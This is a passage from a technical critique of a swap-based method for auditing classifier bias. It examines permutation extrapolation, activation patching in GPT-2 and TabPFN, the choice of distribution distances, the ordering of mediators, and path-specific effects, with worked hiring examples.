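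The classifier will return a prediction for such a row, but its training data included few or no similar students, so it has to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how extrapolation can affect methods that shuffle a column and look at the predictions. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so they knew how much each feature mattered. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 cases, repeating the simulation 50 times.

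When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The forests and neural networks now ranked these two above three others with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight 20% larger. The linear regressions kept the correct order, so the error appeared only when features were correlated and the model was flexible.

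A simpler simulation shows how it arises. Only the first of two features affects the outcome, but the two are strongly correlated, so cases with a high value of one and a low value of the other are rare. Shuffling creates many such cases. A tree in the forest has no training data there, so it predicts an average from one of the nearest regions that has data. The tree may have used the second feature to split off that region, so the forest's prediction changes with a feature that has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks fail differently. Networks trained on different samples give increasingly different predictions as the inputs move away from the data.

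Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found that linear regression is not always safe either. They predicted Boston house prices with a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of features. Shuffling the column for residential zoning raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is 84, so the model did much worse on the shuffled data than guessing the average price for every house would have. They then predicted zoning from the other features and shuffled only the part this prediction left unexplained, after a transformation that keeps values within the observed range. The increase in error fell to 0.72, and zoning was no longer the most important feature. The problem was much milder for the neural network and random forest they trained on the same data, so its size depends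 on the model as well as the rows.

A swap is meant to describe the classifier, so if a forest responds to an irrelevant feature in a region with no data, the swap correctly measures that response. This would matter to someone testing how the forest handles strange inputs. But a bias audit concerns the people the classifier will actually score, and an impact that comes mostly from impossible students or applicants is weak evidence of how it will treat them.

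### What the distortion limit repairs

If Openja and colleagues' cap on distortion means 20% of the range, a swap can change the number of absences by at most 18. Students with fewer than 29 absences then can't cross the split at 46.5, so the girl keeps her two absences. This removes the absurd row, but the cap does not produce the number of absences she would have had as a boy, which might be three or four.

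The cap also applies to each column separately and exempts columns with two values. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with columns for gender and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. Both columns have two values, so the cap would not prevent this. The double swap is worse than a shuffle here because it turns every woman who is not pregnant into a pregnant man, by changing her sex and then reversing her pregnancy value. If her sex had really been different, she would still not be pregnant.

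Restricting swaps to realistic combinations, as Borgonovo and colleagues do with their shuffles, would handle these rows better than a fixed cap. But the swapped mediator could still take the wrong value, because a value can be plausible for a person without being the one that a change in the feature would have caused.

Some rows would still be impossible even if we knew the true responses. The natural direct effect of sex on a pregnant woman's score is defined by changing her sex while keeping her pregnant. Computing it therefore requires a prediction for a pregnant man, and no method of choosing mediator values can avoid this.

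### Mediators inside a neural network

An analyst can obtain the mediator's exact true response in one setting, where the mediator is an activation, one of the many intermediate numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. The analyst runs the network on an altered input, records the activation's value, and inserts that value into a run on the original input. The analyst doesn't have to guess the value, because the network itself determines it. Researchers call this technique activation patching.

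In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In their worked example, the model is given the words "The nurse said that" and assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional increase in the ratio, which here is about 93.

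To find a neuron's indirect effect, they recorded its activation in the "man" sentence and inserted it while the model processed the "nurse" sentence. To find the direct effect, they changed the word but held the neuron at its original value. They tested neurons on 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions. They also tested attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word, using sentences in which they changed "she" to "he".

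The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In the small version of GPT-2, inserting the altered activations for just 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as inserting them for all 144. For neurons, 4% were enough. The heads acted largely independently, and their separate effects added up to within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of the model. But the neurons' separate effects in the small model added up to only 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Adding up results for one mediator at a time, as the total natural impact does, can therefore give a total far from the joint effect.

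Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of the heads roughly added up to the total effect, which they called surprising for such a nonlinear model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation by proving that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network is limited by how much the input change alters each of them. Swapping one pronoun alters them very little, so the interaction is small.

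They calculate the interaction from four runs, as with the four predictions for applicant A. As in the hiring example, the choice of baseline determines whether an indirect effect includes the interaction, and it can change which components look important. On the gender-bias task, the rankings of heads with and without the interaction had a correlation of 0.60. On a task that involves identifying a sentence's indirect object, the correlation was 0.15 in one model.

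Even correct activations can form an unrealistic combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two activations whose natural pairs of values fill a disc. Taking the first activation from one run and the second from another can produce a point outside the disc, even though each value is normal. The same problem arises when swapping data values produces a pregnant man. Grant and colleagues show that an unrealistic combination is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but that it can set off computations that never occur on real inputs. Researchers still disagree about how often this misleads them, according to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

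Some studies alter the recorded activation before inserting it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, by default insert a blend of 40% of the activation from the original prompt and 60% of the activation from a prompt with the gender reversed. They call the result a controlled effect, to distinguish it from what the model does naturally. They describe the natural indirect effect as near zero, but their main table lists values almost identical to the controlled ones, so it is unclear how much the two differ. A layer's controlled indirect effect was also a poor guide to how much intervening there reduced bias, with a correlation of only 0.33 across six layers.

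### Activations in a classifier for tables

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, applied the technique to the kind of data the swapping study uses. Their classifier was TabPFN, a neural network for tables. They used one data set on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and another on young children who might have a urinary tract infection. The sensitive feature in both was race, reduced to two categories.

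Anderson and colleagues ran each person's row and a counterfactual version of it through the network, then exchanged the activations of one layer between the two runs to separate direct from indirect effects. These effects have the same names as those in the hiring example but describe a different path. An indirect effect through layer 10 measures how much of the altered row's influence passes through that layer, not how much of race's influence passes through the number of prior offences. The number of prior offences is an input, so the network can't compute what it would have been if the defendant's race had been different.

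Anderson and colleagues therefore still needed a way to produce the counterfactual row, and they tried two. The first changed only race, as a single swap does. The second used a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to predict which other features the change would have affected and what values they would have taken. They discarded predictions that violated the dependencies an algorithm had found in the data, which left 271 of 398 pairs for the children and 2,853 of 3,696 for the defendants.

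To counteract the effect of race, they steered the model during prediction by adding a multiple of the difference in layer 10's activations between the original and counterfactual rows. They chose layer 10 because switching off its contribution reduced the effect of race the most, though only by 1.6%. Steering significantly reduced the total effect of race in seven of eight tests, including tests on the data set that the steering direction did not come from.

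The source of the counterfactual rows made a clear difference. When steering worked, directions from the race-only changes reduced the effect of race on the predicted probability by 0.089 to 0.154, but accuracy fell by up to 5.5 percentage points. Directions from the language model's rows reduced the effect by 0.018 to 0.088 and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. In the one failure, a direction from race-only changes to the defendants' data increased the effect of race on those same defendants by 0.165. Anderson and colleagues suspect that this happened because other features that correlate strongly with race stayed fixed, and that changing only race can create unrealistic inputs. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the two sets of rows also differed in size and only one was filtered.

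## What does a distance between two sets of predictions measure?

Each row of the test set has two predictions, one from before the swap and one from after. Openja and colleagues don't compare each person's two predictions. They take the share of people who get each prediction before the swap and the share after it, then calculate a single distance between the two distributions. This measures how much the overall distribution of scores has changed, which can differ greatly from how much each person's score has changed.

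### The four distances

Let p(y) and q(y) be the shares of rows with prediction y in the two tables. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions of predictions are identical and 1 if they have no predictions in common. It can't be larger than the share of rows whose predictions changed.

The Hellinger distance takes square roots first:

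H = √( ½ Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))² )

Like the total variation distance, the Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1, but it gives more weight to changes in rare predictions. If the share of applicants who get an interview rises from 1% to 6%, the Hellinger distance is 0.10. If it rises from 50% to 55%, the Hellinger distance is 0.04. The total variation distance is 0.05 in both cases.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on an older measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). That measure depends on which distribution comes first, and it is infinite if some prediction occurs in p but never in q. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, a = (p + q)/2:

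JS = ½ KL(p, a) + ½ KL(q, a)

Its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

The Wasserstein distance uses the cumulative shares F_p(y) and F_q(y), the shares of rows with a prediction of y or less:

W = ∫ |F_p(y) − F_q(y)| dy

The Wasserstein-1 distance is also called the earth mover's distance because it is the smallest average movement that would turn one set of scores into the other. It is in the same units as the score, so it can't exceed 1 for scores between 0 and 1.

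These examples show how differently the four behave:

| Change in the predictions | Hellinger | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share interviewed rises from 30% to 50% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Women scored as men, being male adds 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Women scored as men, being male adds 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

The first row concerns a yes-or-no decision. The second uses the first hiring score, f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4m, which gives women 0.2 or 0.6. Changing their sex raises these scores to 0.3 or 0.7. No score occurs both before and after the change, so the first three distances are at their maximum. They would stay at their maximum however small the shift was, as the third row shows. Only the Wasserstein distance depends on how far the scores moved.

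Analysts usually deal with this by sorting scores into bins, but the result depends on the bins. With two bins, below and above 0.5, the first three distances in the second row would all be zero. Openja and colleagues' formulas sum over all possible predictions and don't mention bins, so anyone repeating the work has to choose the bins themselves.

Some of these distances also take a very large number of samples to estimate accurately, according to *humancompatible.detect* (2025), which presents a Python toolkit for finding bias. That warning is about distributions of whole data sets, which have many columns. A single column of scores needs far fewer samples.

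The choice of distance also changes the measured impact on real data. For sex and mother's education in the Portuguese student data, Openja and colleagues report a combined direct and indirect impact of 0.40 with the Hellinger distance, 0.21 with total variation and 0.08 with Jensen–Shannon. With the Wasserstein distance, the impact rounds to zero.

### When the changes cancel out

Suppose a score depends only on sex. Half the people in the test set are women, who all score 0.3, and half are men, who all score 0.7. Swapping everyone's sex changes every score by 0.4, but half the people still score 0.3 and half still score 0.7, so all four distances are zero.

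Openja and colleagues state that a divergence of zero indicates that the feature is not a potential source of bias. In this example, however, the divergence is zero even though sex is the only feature the classifier uses. A nonzero divergence is safer to interpret, because a swap can change the distribution of scores only if the classifier uses the feature.

The result also depends on how evenly the feature divides the test set. Take the same score and a swap ratio of 50%. With 80 men and 20 women, the swap leaves about 50 of each, and the Wasserstein distance is about 0.12. With 50 men and 50 women, it is about zero. The average person's score moves by 0.2 in both cases. More generally, if a two-valued feature adds b to the score and is unrelated to the other inputs, then on average over many rows

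W = r × |b| × |1 − 2s|

where r is the swap ratio and s is the share of people in one of the categories. A feature that splits people 95 to 5 can therefore get a larger impact than one that splits them evenly, even if the classifier gives it less weight.

Cancellation also affects the four job applicants from the earlier example. Row by row, the direct impact was 0.05 and the indirect impact 0.20. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 in both comparisons and total variation is 0.5, so neither shows that experience matters four times as much as sex. In the indirect comparison, applicant A rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while applicant D falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The Wasserstein distance depends only on the smallest total movement that turns one set of scores into the other, which is to move 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.7.

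The swapping procedure is partly the cause. Openja and colleagues' formal definition of the direct impact compares the predictions when everyone is assigned one category of the feature with the predictions when everyone is assigned the other. In the example with 0.3 and 0.7, everyone would score 0.3 as a woman and 0.7 as a man, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.4. Swapping instead recodes women as men and men as women, so the changes in their scores can offset each other.

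But setting the whole column to one value doesn't always reveal a feature's effect. For example, a classifier might give fathers and childless women a score of 0.7, and mothers and childless men a score of 0.3. If half the people in the group have children, scoring everyone as a woman gives half of them 0.3 and half 0.7, and so does scoring everyone as a man. The distance is again zero, even though each person's score depends on their sex.

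### Adding distances without signs

A distance is never negative, so it can't show whether a feature raises or lowers scores. This matters most when Openja and colleagues add the direct and indirect impacts together.

Suppose an employer wants trainees and marks experienced applicants down:

f(x, m) = 0.6 + 0.1x − 0.5m

As before, 30% of women and 50% of men have experience. Being male directly adds 0.1 to the score, which is the natural direct effect. It also raises the share with experience by 20 percentage points, which lowers the average score by 0.1, so the natural indirect effect is −0.1 and the total effect is zero. The corresponding Wasserstein distances are both 0.1, even with the correct mediator values, and their sum is 0.2.

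The 0.1 is relevant to someone who objects to any direct use of sex, and the zero to someone asking whether women score lower overall because of their sex. The sum of 0.2 doesn't address either concern, and it would be the same if both effects favoured men.

Signed average changes add up if each step starts from the table where the previous one ended. The average change from swapping the feature, plus the average change from then swapping the mediator, equals the average change from swapping both. The two comparisons in the double swap start from different tables and end at the same one, so an interaction would make even their signed sum differ from the total.

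The Jensen–Shannon divergences of successive steps do not add up to the divergence of the whole change, even when the steps go in the same direction. If the share of applicants interviewed rises from 30% to 50% and then to 70%, each step has a divergence of 0.021, but the divergence between 30% and 70% is 0.082, about twice their sum. One large effect therefore has a greater divergence than the total for several small effects that produce the same change.

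For these reasons, the "total natural impact" is better read as a rough index of how strongly the distribution of predictions responds to a set of swaps, and it is not a total effect.

### Hellinger values above the maximum

Some of the reported Hellinger values are impossible. Each figure in the tables of feature–mediator pairs is the sum of a direct and an indirect impact. Each impact is a Hellinger distance, which can't exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed 2. But the table for the Florida defendants gives 2.58 for age and prior offences, and the table for the Portuguese bank's marketing calls gives 2.51 for call duration and personal loans. Nine entries in these two tables are above 2.

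Smaller values can be wrong too. A Hellinger distance can't exceed the square root of the total variation distance between the same two distributions, so the reported total variation figures put a tighter limit on the Hellinger ones:

| Feature and mediator | Total variation, reported sum | Largest possible Hellinger sum | Hellinger, reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and prior offences (defendants) | 0.43 | 0.93 | 2.58 |
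| Call duration and personal loan (bank) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 2.51 |
| Race and sex (defendants) | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

The third pair is within 0 to 2 but still too high, unless the two distances came from different versions of the predictions, such as scores for one and yes-or-no decisions for the other.

A likely explanation is that the program applied the Hellinger formula to the lists of individual predictions. The formula is meant for shares that add up to 1, but a list of 1,000 scores can add up to several hundred. The result then grows with the square root of the number of rows. Suppose a swap lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4 in half the rows. The formula would give 0.20 for 30 rows and 1.18 for 1,000 rows.

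This explanation fits the tables. The heart-disease data cover only about 300 patients, so a test set of one tenth has about 30, and no Hellinger value there is above 0.39. The Florida data cover more than 10,000 defendants. But using counts of people instead of shares would inflate the values similarly, so the explanation remains an inference until someone checks it against the published code.

If the Hellinger formula was applied directly to the two lists of predictions, the resulting figures can't be compared between data sets of different sizes. They would also have an accidental advantage. With both lists in the same order, the formula would compare each person's prediction with their own earlier one, so increases for some people would not cancel out decreases for others.

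### Why impacts grow with the swap ratio

Simple arithmetic explains why the distances in the experiments grew with the swap ratio. If p is the original distribution of predictions and q is the distribution after swapping every row, then swapping a random share r of the rows gives, on average,

(1 − r) × p + r × q

The gap between this mixture and p is r times the gap between q and p, so total variation and Wasserstein distances rise in proportion to r. Raising r from 10% to 70% should make them about seven times as large. Dividing the distances by r removes this dependence.

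The Jensen–Shannon divergence needs a different correction because, when the distributions overlap, it grows roughly with the square of the fraction of rows swapped. In the interview example, swapping every row raises the share interviewed from 30% to 50% and gives a divergence of 0.021. Swapping half the rows raises the share to 40% and gives a divergence of 0.0055, about a quarter as much.

An analyst has little reason to swap only some of the rows. The classifier can score every row with both its original and its swapped values, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a swap ratio.

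### Comparing each person's two predictions

The simplest alternative is to subtract each person's original prediction from their new one and keep the sign. This needs no additional queries, because the program has already made both predictions. The table compares it with two of the distances, using the first hiring score and a test set with equal numbers of women and men, all with their sex swapped:

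| Measure | Women scored as men | Men scored as women | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed change | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Average size of change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Increases and decreases can also cancel out in the average signed change, so it needs to be reported by group or alongside the average size of the changes. The Wasserstein distance is at least the size of the average signed change and at most the average size of the changes. If everyone's score moves in the same direction, these three quantities are equal.

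Averages by group can also reveal interactions, such as the one in the second hiring score, where experience counts for more in a man's application. In the example of mothers and fathers, averaging by parental status shows that being male adds 0.4 for parents and subtracts 0.4 for non-parents.

FairLens, a tool in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, measures bias in data and reports a distance, a head count and a p-value for each group. In its sample output, the distance is 0.156 for 9,023 African-Americans and 0.351 for 1,004 married white people. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one. Both p-values here are extremely small, but the smaller distance has the smaller p-value because it comes from a much larger group, so a p-value can't replace a measure of the size of the difference.

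Swapping results vary partly because the program chooses rows at random. For the score that depends only on sex, with 50 women, 50 men and a swap ratio of 50%, the program will rarely choose exactly 25 of each. This imbalance alone produces a total variation distance of about 0.04 on average. Swapping every row removes this error, but if a feature has many values, the replacement is also random, so the analyst should repeat the swap and report how much the results vary.

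The test set is a sample of people, so estimates computed from it are uncertain. For a paired average, the usual standard error measures this uncertainty. With 100 women and the second hiring score, the estimated direct effect of 0.16 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.02. Openja and colleagues' tables of pairs give single numbers without margins of error.

Training adds another source of chance, because it usually gives even an irrelevant feature a small weight. If a classifier ignored the feature, its impact would be exactly zero, since swapping its values couldn't change the predictions. To see how large an impact can arise by chance, an analyst can add a column of coin tosses to the training data, retrain the model and swap that column's values in the test set. Repeating this with new coin tosses gives a range of impacts for a feature known to be irrelevant. A real feature's rank may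 be due to noise if its impact falls within that range.

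## How is it decided which features are mediators?

A data table can't show which features are mediators, because the same column is a mediator if it comes after the feature in the causal order but may be a confounder if it comes before. Suppose the first hiring score, f(x, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.4m, stays the same, but x is now 1 for applicants with a professional certificate. As before, 30% of applicants with x = 0 and 50% of those with x = 1 have five years' experience.

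The same table of applicants can arise whether experience is a mediator or a confounder. If the certificate helps people find work, experience is a mediator. Getting the certificate then raises the average score by 0.18, and 0.08 of this comes through experience. If instead experienced people are more likely to take the certificate, experience is a confounder. The certificate then raises the average score by only 0.10, and the other 0.08 of the gap between applicants with and without the certificate is spurious.

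Openja and colleagues cite Pearl and Mackenzie's warning that confusing a mediator with a confounder is the biggest mistake in causal inference, because analysts should adjust for confounders but not for mediators. They also acknowledge that an analyst may be unsure which way an influence runs. To handle this, they put the features in order and let only later features be mediators for earlier ones.

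### The ordering rule

The user can fix all or part of the order, for example by placing race and gender before job and income. A statistical rule then orders the rest. It starts from the philosopher Patrick Suppes's definition of a "prima facie" cause. Event a is a prima facie cause of event b if it happens earlier and makes b more likely:

t_a < t_b and P(b | a) > P(b | not a)

The second condition is called probability raising. Most data sets don't include the times needed for the first condition, so Openja and colleagues use frequency instead, treating the more frequent of two positively associated events as the earlier one.

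Probability raising can't determine the direction, because it always holds both ways. Take 100 men and 100 women with the usual shares of experience:

| | Experience | No experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Women | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Being a man raises the chance of having experience from 30% to 50%, and having experience raises the chance of being a man from 42% (50 of 120) to 63% (50 of 80). Both statements are equivalent to P(a, b) > P(a)P(b), which stays the same if a and b are swapped. Openja and colleagues write the condition backwards, with the effect raising the probability of the cause, but the two versions are equivalent.

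They also compare how strongly each event raises the probability of the other. Being a man multiplies the chance of experience by 1.67, while experience multiplies the chance of being a man by 1.5, so sex comes first. However, for positively associated events this is just another way of comparing frequencies:

P(a) > P(b) if and only if P(b | a) / P(b | not a) > P(a | b) / P(a | not b)

The table has more men (100) than people with experience (80), so there are also more men without experience (50) than experienced people who aren't men (30). This makes the first ratio larger, so the direction depends only on how common each feature is.

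### The same people in a different order

The rule correctly put sex before experience, but only because "man" and "experience" were the events. We could equally have chosen the opposite categories:

| Event for sex | Event for experience | Association | More frequent event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man (100) | Experience (80) | Positive | Man | Sex comes first |
| Woman (100) | No experience (120) | Positive | No experience | Experience comes first |
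| Woman (100) | Experience (80) | Negative | – | No pair |
| Man (100) | No experience (120) | Negative | – | No pair |

With the second choice, sex becomes a mediator for experience, which would mean that gaining experience could change an applicant's sex. With the last two, the program skips the pair because it only swaps pairs that pass the probability-raising test. All four rows describe the same 200 people, and Openja and colleagues' definition of the rule doesn't specify which category to use.

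Another problem is that a numeric feature's frequency depends on where the analyst splits it. If the event were "more than 46 absences", the rule would probably put absences near the end of the order, but splitting at the median could move them much earlier.

Users can prevent some of these errors by specifying the order themselves. But Openja and colleagues also require the user's order to satisfy the statistical condition. This partly defeats the purpose of asking users, which was to add knowledge that the frequencies don't reflect.

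The rule also doesn't distinguish between one feature affecting another and a third feature affecting both. In the earlier loan example, age links marriage and income, so the rule would make one of them a mediator for the other even if neither affected the other.

### Why frequency works for tumours

The rule comes from cancer research. In *Inferring tree causal models of cancer progression with probability raising*, Olde Loohuis, Caravagna and colleagues (2013) tried to find the order in which tumours acquire mutations. Their data showed which mutations each tumour had at one point in time, but not when each had occurred.

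Frequency can replace time here because a cell passes its mutations on to its descendants. Suppose mutation b arises only in cells that already have mutation a. Every tumour with b also has a, while some tumours have a but not yet b, so a is more frequent. Olde Loohuis and colleagues proved that their method recovers the correct tree of mutations if the data come from such a process and the number of samples grows without limit.

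They explicitly assume that each mutation has at most one cause and that the data include all the relevant mutations, and they aim to find the order of events rather than causes as such. They warn that late events with several causes can be frequent, and that these need different treatment. Their method also keeps only the best-supported cause of each mutation and discards links that are too weak. Openja and colleagues borrow the comparison of frequencies but not these further steps.

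Even for tumours, the order can be uncertain. Olde Loohuis and colleagues built a tree of seven chromosome changes from 87 ovarian cancer samples, then repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples. Only 8.6% of the resamples produced exactly the same tree.

Personal traits don't accumulate in this way. Nobody needs a housing loan before they can turn 50, and people who had a loan may have paid it off. Education, job and health each have many causes. In cancer research, the event is also clearly the mutation rather than its absence, whereas neither category of sex is a more natural choice of event than the other.

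### The orders in the experiments

Openja and colleagues give these orders for their four data sets:

| Data set | Place in the paper | Order, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese students | Main text and captions | Sex, age, activities, mother's education, health, family support, free time, going out, romantic relationship, father's job, reason for choosing the school, family relationships, study time, paid classes, internet access, weekend drinking, nursery school, parents living together, school support, travel time, plans for higher education, guardian, absences |
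| Heart patients | Main text and captions | Sex, age, resting ECG, heart scan result ("thal"), angina during exercise, type of chest pain, cholesterol, maximum heart rate, blood pressure, blood sugar, number of major vessels, ECG change during exercise |
| Florida defendants | Main text | Race, sex, age, prior offences, degree of charge |
| Florida defendants | Figure caption | Race, sex, age, degree of charge, prior offences |
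| Florida defendants | Table caption | Race, sex, prior offences, degree of charge |
| Bank clients | Main text and table caption | Housing loan, job, education, balance, number of calls, age, credit in default, personal loan, call duration |
| Bank clients | Figure caption | Age, education, job, personal loan, balance, housing loan, call duration, number of calls, credit in default |

For the student data, Openja and colleagues fixed only sex and age by hand and left the other 21 features to the rule. In the resulting order, nursery school comes after weekend drinking, and a mother's education comes after her child's activities. The program therefore swapped activities and mother's education together, which treats the mother's education as something her child's activities could change.

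The first bank order has a similar error. It puts housing loans before age, which makes age a possible mediator of the impact of having a housing loan. Of the six pairs reported for housing loans, the pair with age has the largest impact, 0.50 by total variation distance.

The conflicting orders matter too. The two bank orders differ on 15 of the 36 pairs of features, including housing loans and age. For the defendants, one caption omits age, which the table below it includes. The other two orders differ on prior offences and the degree of the charge. This pair has an impact of 0.11, which counts towards whichever feature comes first and leaves the other with a total of zero.

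In the reported results, 9 of the 31 pairs in the bank table and 7 of the 52 in the heart table also contradict the order given with them. One of the heart pairs lists a patient's age as a mediator for the resting ECG.

These backward pairs form loops. In the bank table, age is a mediator for the number of calls, education is a mediator for age, and the number of calls is a mediator for education. No single order could produce this loop, and neither could sorting by frequency, because each feature would have to be more frequent than itself. The table may combine results from several runs with different orders, but the published description doesn't explain the loop.

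### Early features have more pairs

The order also affects how features rank by total natural impact, because earlier features have more pairs to add up. Suppose a classifier adds up the 23 student features with equal weights, every feature has two values, and every pair passes the test. Sex comes first and has 22 pairs, each with a direct and an indirect impact. If we measure impact by the average size of the change in each person's score, the total for sex is 44 times its single-swap impact. The total for age is 42 times its own, and so on down to zero for absences, a ranking produced by the order alone.

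Dividing each total by the number of pairs would reduce this advantage, but the result would still not be the feature's total effect, because the pairs overlap.

### Routes shared by several mediators

To see the overlap, add a second mediator to the hiring example. Let e be 1 for applicants with a degree, and let the score be

f(x, e, m) = 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.1e + 0.4m

Suppose 40% of women and 60% of men have degrees, and a degree helps people gain experience. The chance of having five years' experience is 0.1 + 0.1x + 0.5e, which still averages 30% for women and 50% for men. Sex now affects the score by four routes:

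| Route | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Sex → score | 0.10 |
| Sex → degree → score | 0.02 |
| Sex → experience → score | 0.04 |
| Sex → degree → experience → score | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.20 |

Treating the degree as the only mediator, and letting experience respond to it, gives an indirect effect of 0.06. Treating experience as the only mediator gives 0.08. The sum, 0.14, is larger than the true indirect effect of 0.10 because both analyses include the path through the degree and then experience.

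The direct effects overlap as well. In the first analysis, the "direct" effect is everything that does not pass through the degree, which is 0.14. In the second it is 0.12. Each analysis divides the same total effect of 0.20, so adding the direct and indirect effects from both gives 0.40. With 22 mediators, the sum would be 22 times the total effect.

This assumes that the analyst knows how the mediators respond. The double swap instead reverses each mediator while holding the other fixed. The estimated direct and indirect impacts are 0.1 and 0.1 for the degree, and 0.1 and 0.4 for experience. They add up to 0.7 per chosen row, more than three times the true total effect.

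### Treating the mediators as one block

The analyst can avoid this overlap by treating all the mediators as a single block. The earlier definitions of the NDE and NIE still apply, with M standing for degree and experience together. Here the NDE and NIE are both 0.10, and each route counts once. The analyst only has to decide which features sex can influence. It doesn't matter whether degrees lead to experience or the reverse, so the analyst doesn't have to order the mediators, even for a feature with 22 of them.

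A single swap is enough to estimate the direct effect, and it doesn't require the analyst to identify the mediators. An ordering error can therefore distort the double swap's results but not the single swap's.

To calculate the NIE of the block, the analyst still has to estimate from data how all the mediators would change together. Confounding between sex and the mediators would bias that estimate. The block's NIE also combines the effects through degrees and experience, which an employer may need to separate if only one of those features is relevant to the job.

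### When the routes can't be separated

Analysts can sometimes divide the block's effect into effects along separate routes, called path-specific effects. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when controlled experiments could measure them. The obstacle is a variable they called a recanting witness, which lies on both a route the analyst wants to include and one the analyst wants to leave out.

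In the hiring example, the degree is a recanting witness. To isolate the path from sex to degree to score, we give a woman the degree status she would have had as a man. But her experience must stay at the level she reached with her actual degree status, or the change in score would also include the path through experience. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that the witness gets its name because it "changes the story" between one path and the other.

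*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports Avin and colleagues' result that data can identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. The result assumes that the causal graph has no hidden variables and that the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent. In other words, each arrow leaving the feature can carry only one value. The example here violates this condition because the arrow from sex to degree would have to carry "man" for one route and "woman" for the other.

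A different score shows what goes wrong. Suppose only applicants with both a degree and experience get extra credit:

f(e, m) = 0.2 + 0.5em

As before, 40% of women have degrees and 60% would have had them as men. These shares could arise in at least two ways. In one, every woman with a degree would also have had one as a man, as would a third of the women without one. In another, the women who would have had degrees as men are exactly those who don't have one now.

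| Effect on women's average score | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → degree → score | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Sex → degree → experience → score | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Both routes through the degree | +0.06 | +0.06 |

In the second possibility, the women who gain a degree rarely have experience, so few of them get the credit, while the women who lose a degree are the most likely to have had it. No data or experiment could distinguish the two possibilities, because nobody can observe the same person's education both as a woman and as a man. The effect of the first route could therefore be positive or negative, but the combined effect is 0.06 either way.

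An analyst with access to the classifier f can sometimes separate the effects despite the recanting witness. If the score adds up its inputs, as in the example with four routes, only the average of each input matters, so the analyst can find the separate effects of 0.02 and 0.04. If the two mediators interact, knowing f is not enough.

For two linked mediators, *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) shows that standard assumptions identify the direct effect, the effect through the second mediator alone, and the combined effect of the two routes through the first. In the example with four routes, these effects are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.06. To divide the effects this way, the analyst must again know the order of the mediators, in this case that degrees affect experience and not the reverse.

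*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists three conditions from earlier work for the route through the second mediator alone. Both values of the feature must be possible for every kind of person, certain pairs of variables must have no unmeasured confounders, and some quantities from different counterfactual worlds must be independent. Robins and Richardson dispute this last kind of assumption. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) relaxes the second condition with four strategies that use proxy variables to handle unmeasured confounding.

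## What did the tests on four data sets find?

Openja and colleagues ranked the features of four classifiers by single swaps and by double swaps, then compared both rankings with SHAP, a standard measure of how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They concluded that single swaps largely agree with SHAP, while double swaps reveal features, such as a student's sex, that influence the prediction through mediators. Their tables support much less than this, because the formula they used to measure agreement makes even unrelated rankings look similar, and the double-swap ranking on the student data mostly repeats the order in which the features were placed beforehand.

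### The experiments

| Data set | People | What the classifier predicts | Features swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools | Final grade | 23 |
| Cleveland Heart | About 300 patients | Heart disease | 12 |
| COMPAS | More than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida | Reoffending | 5 |
| Bank | Clients a Portuguese bank telephoned | Whether the client opens a term deposit | 9 |

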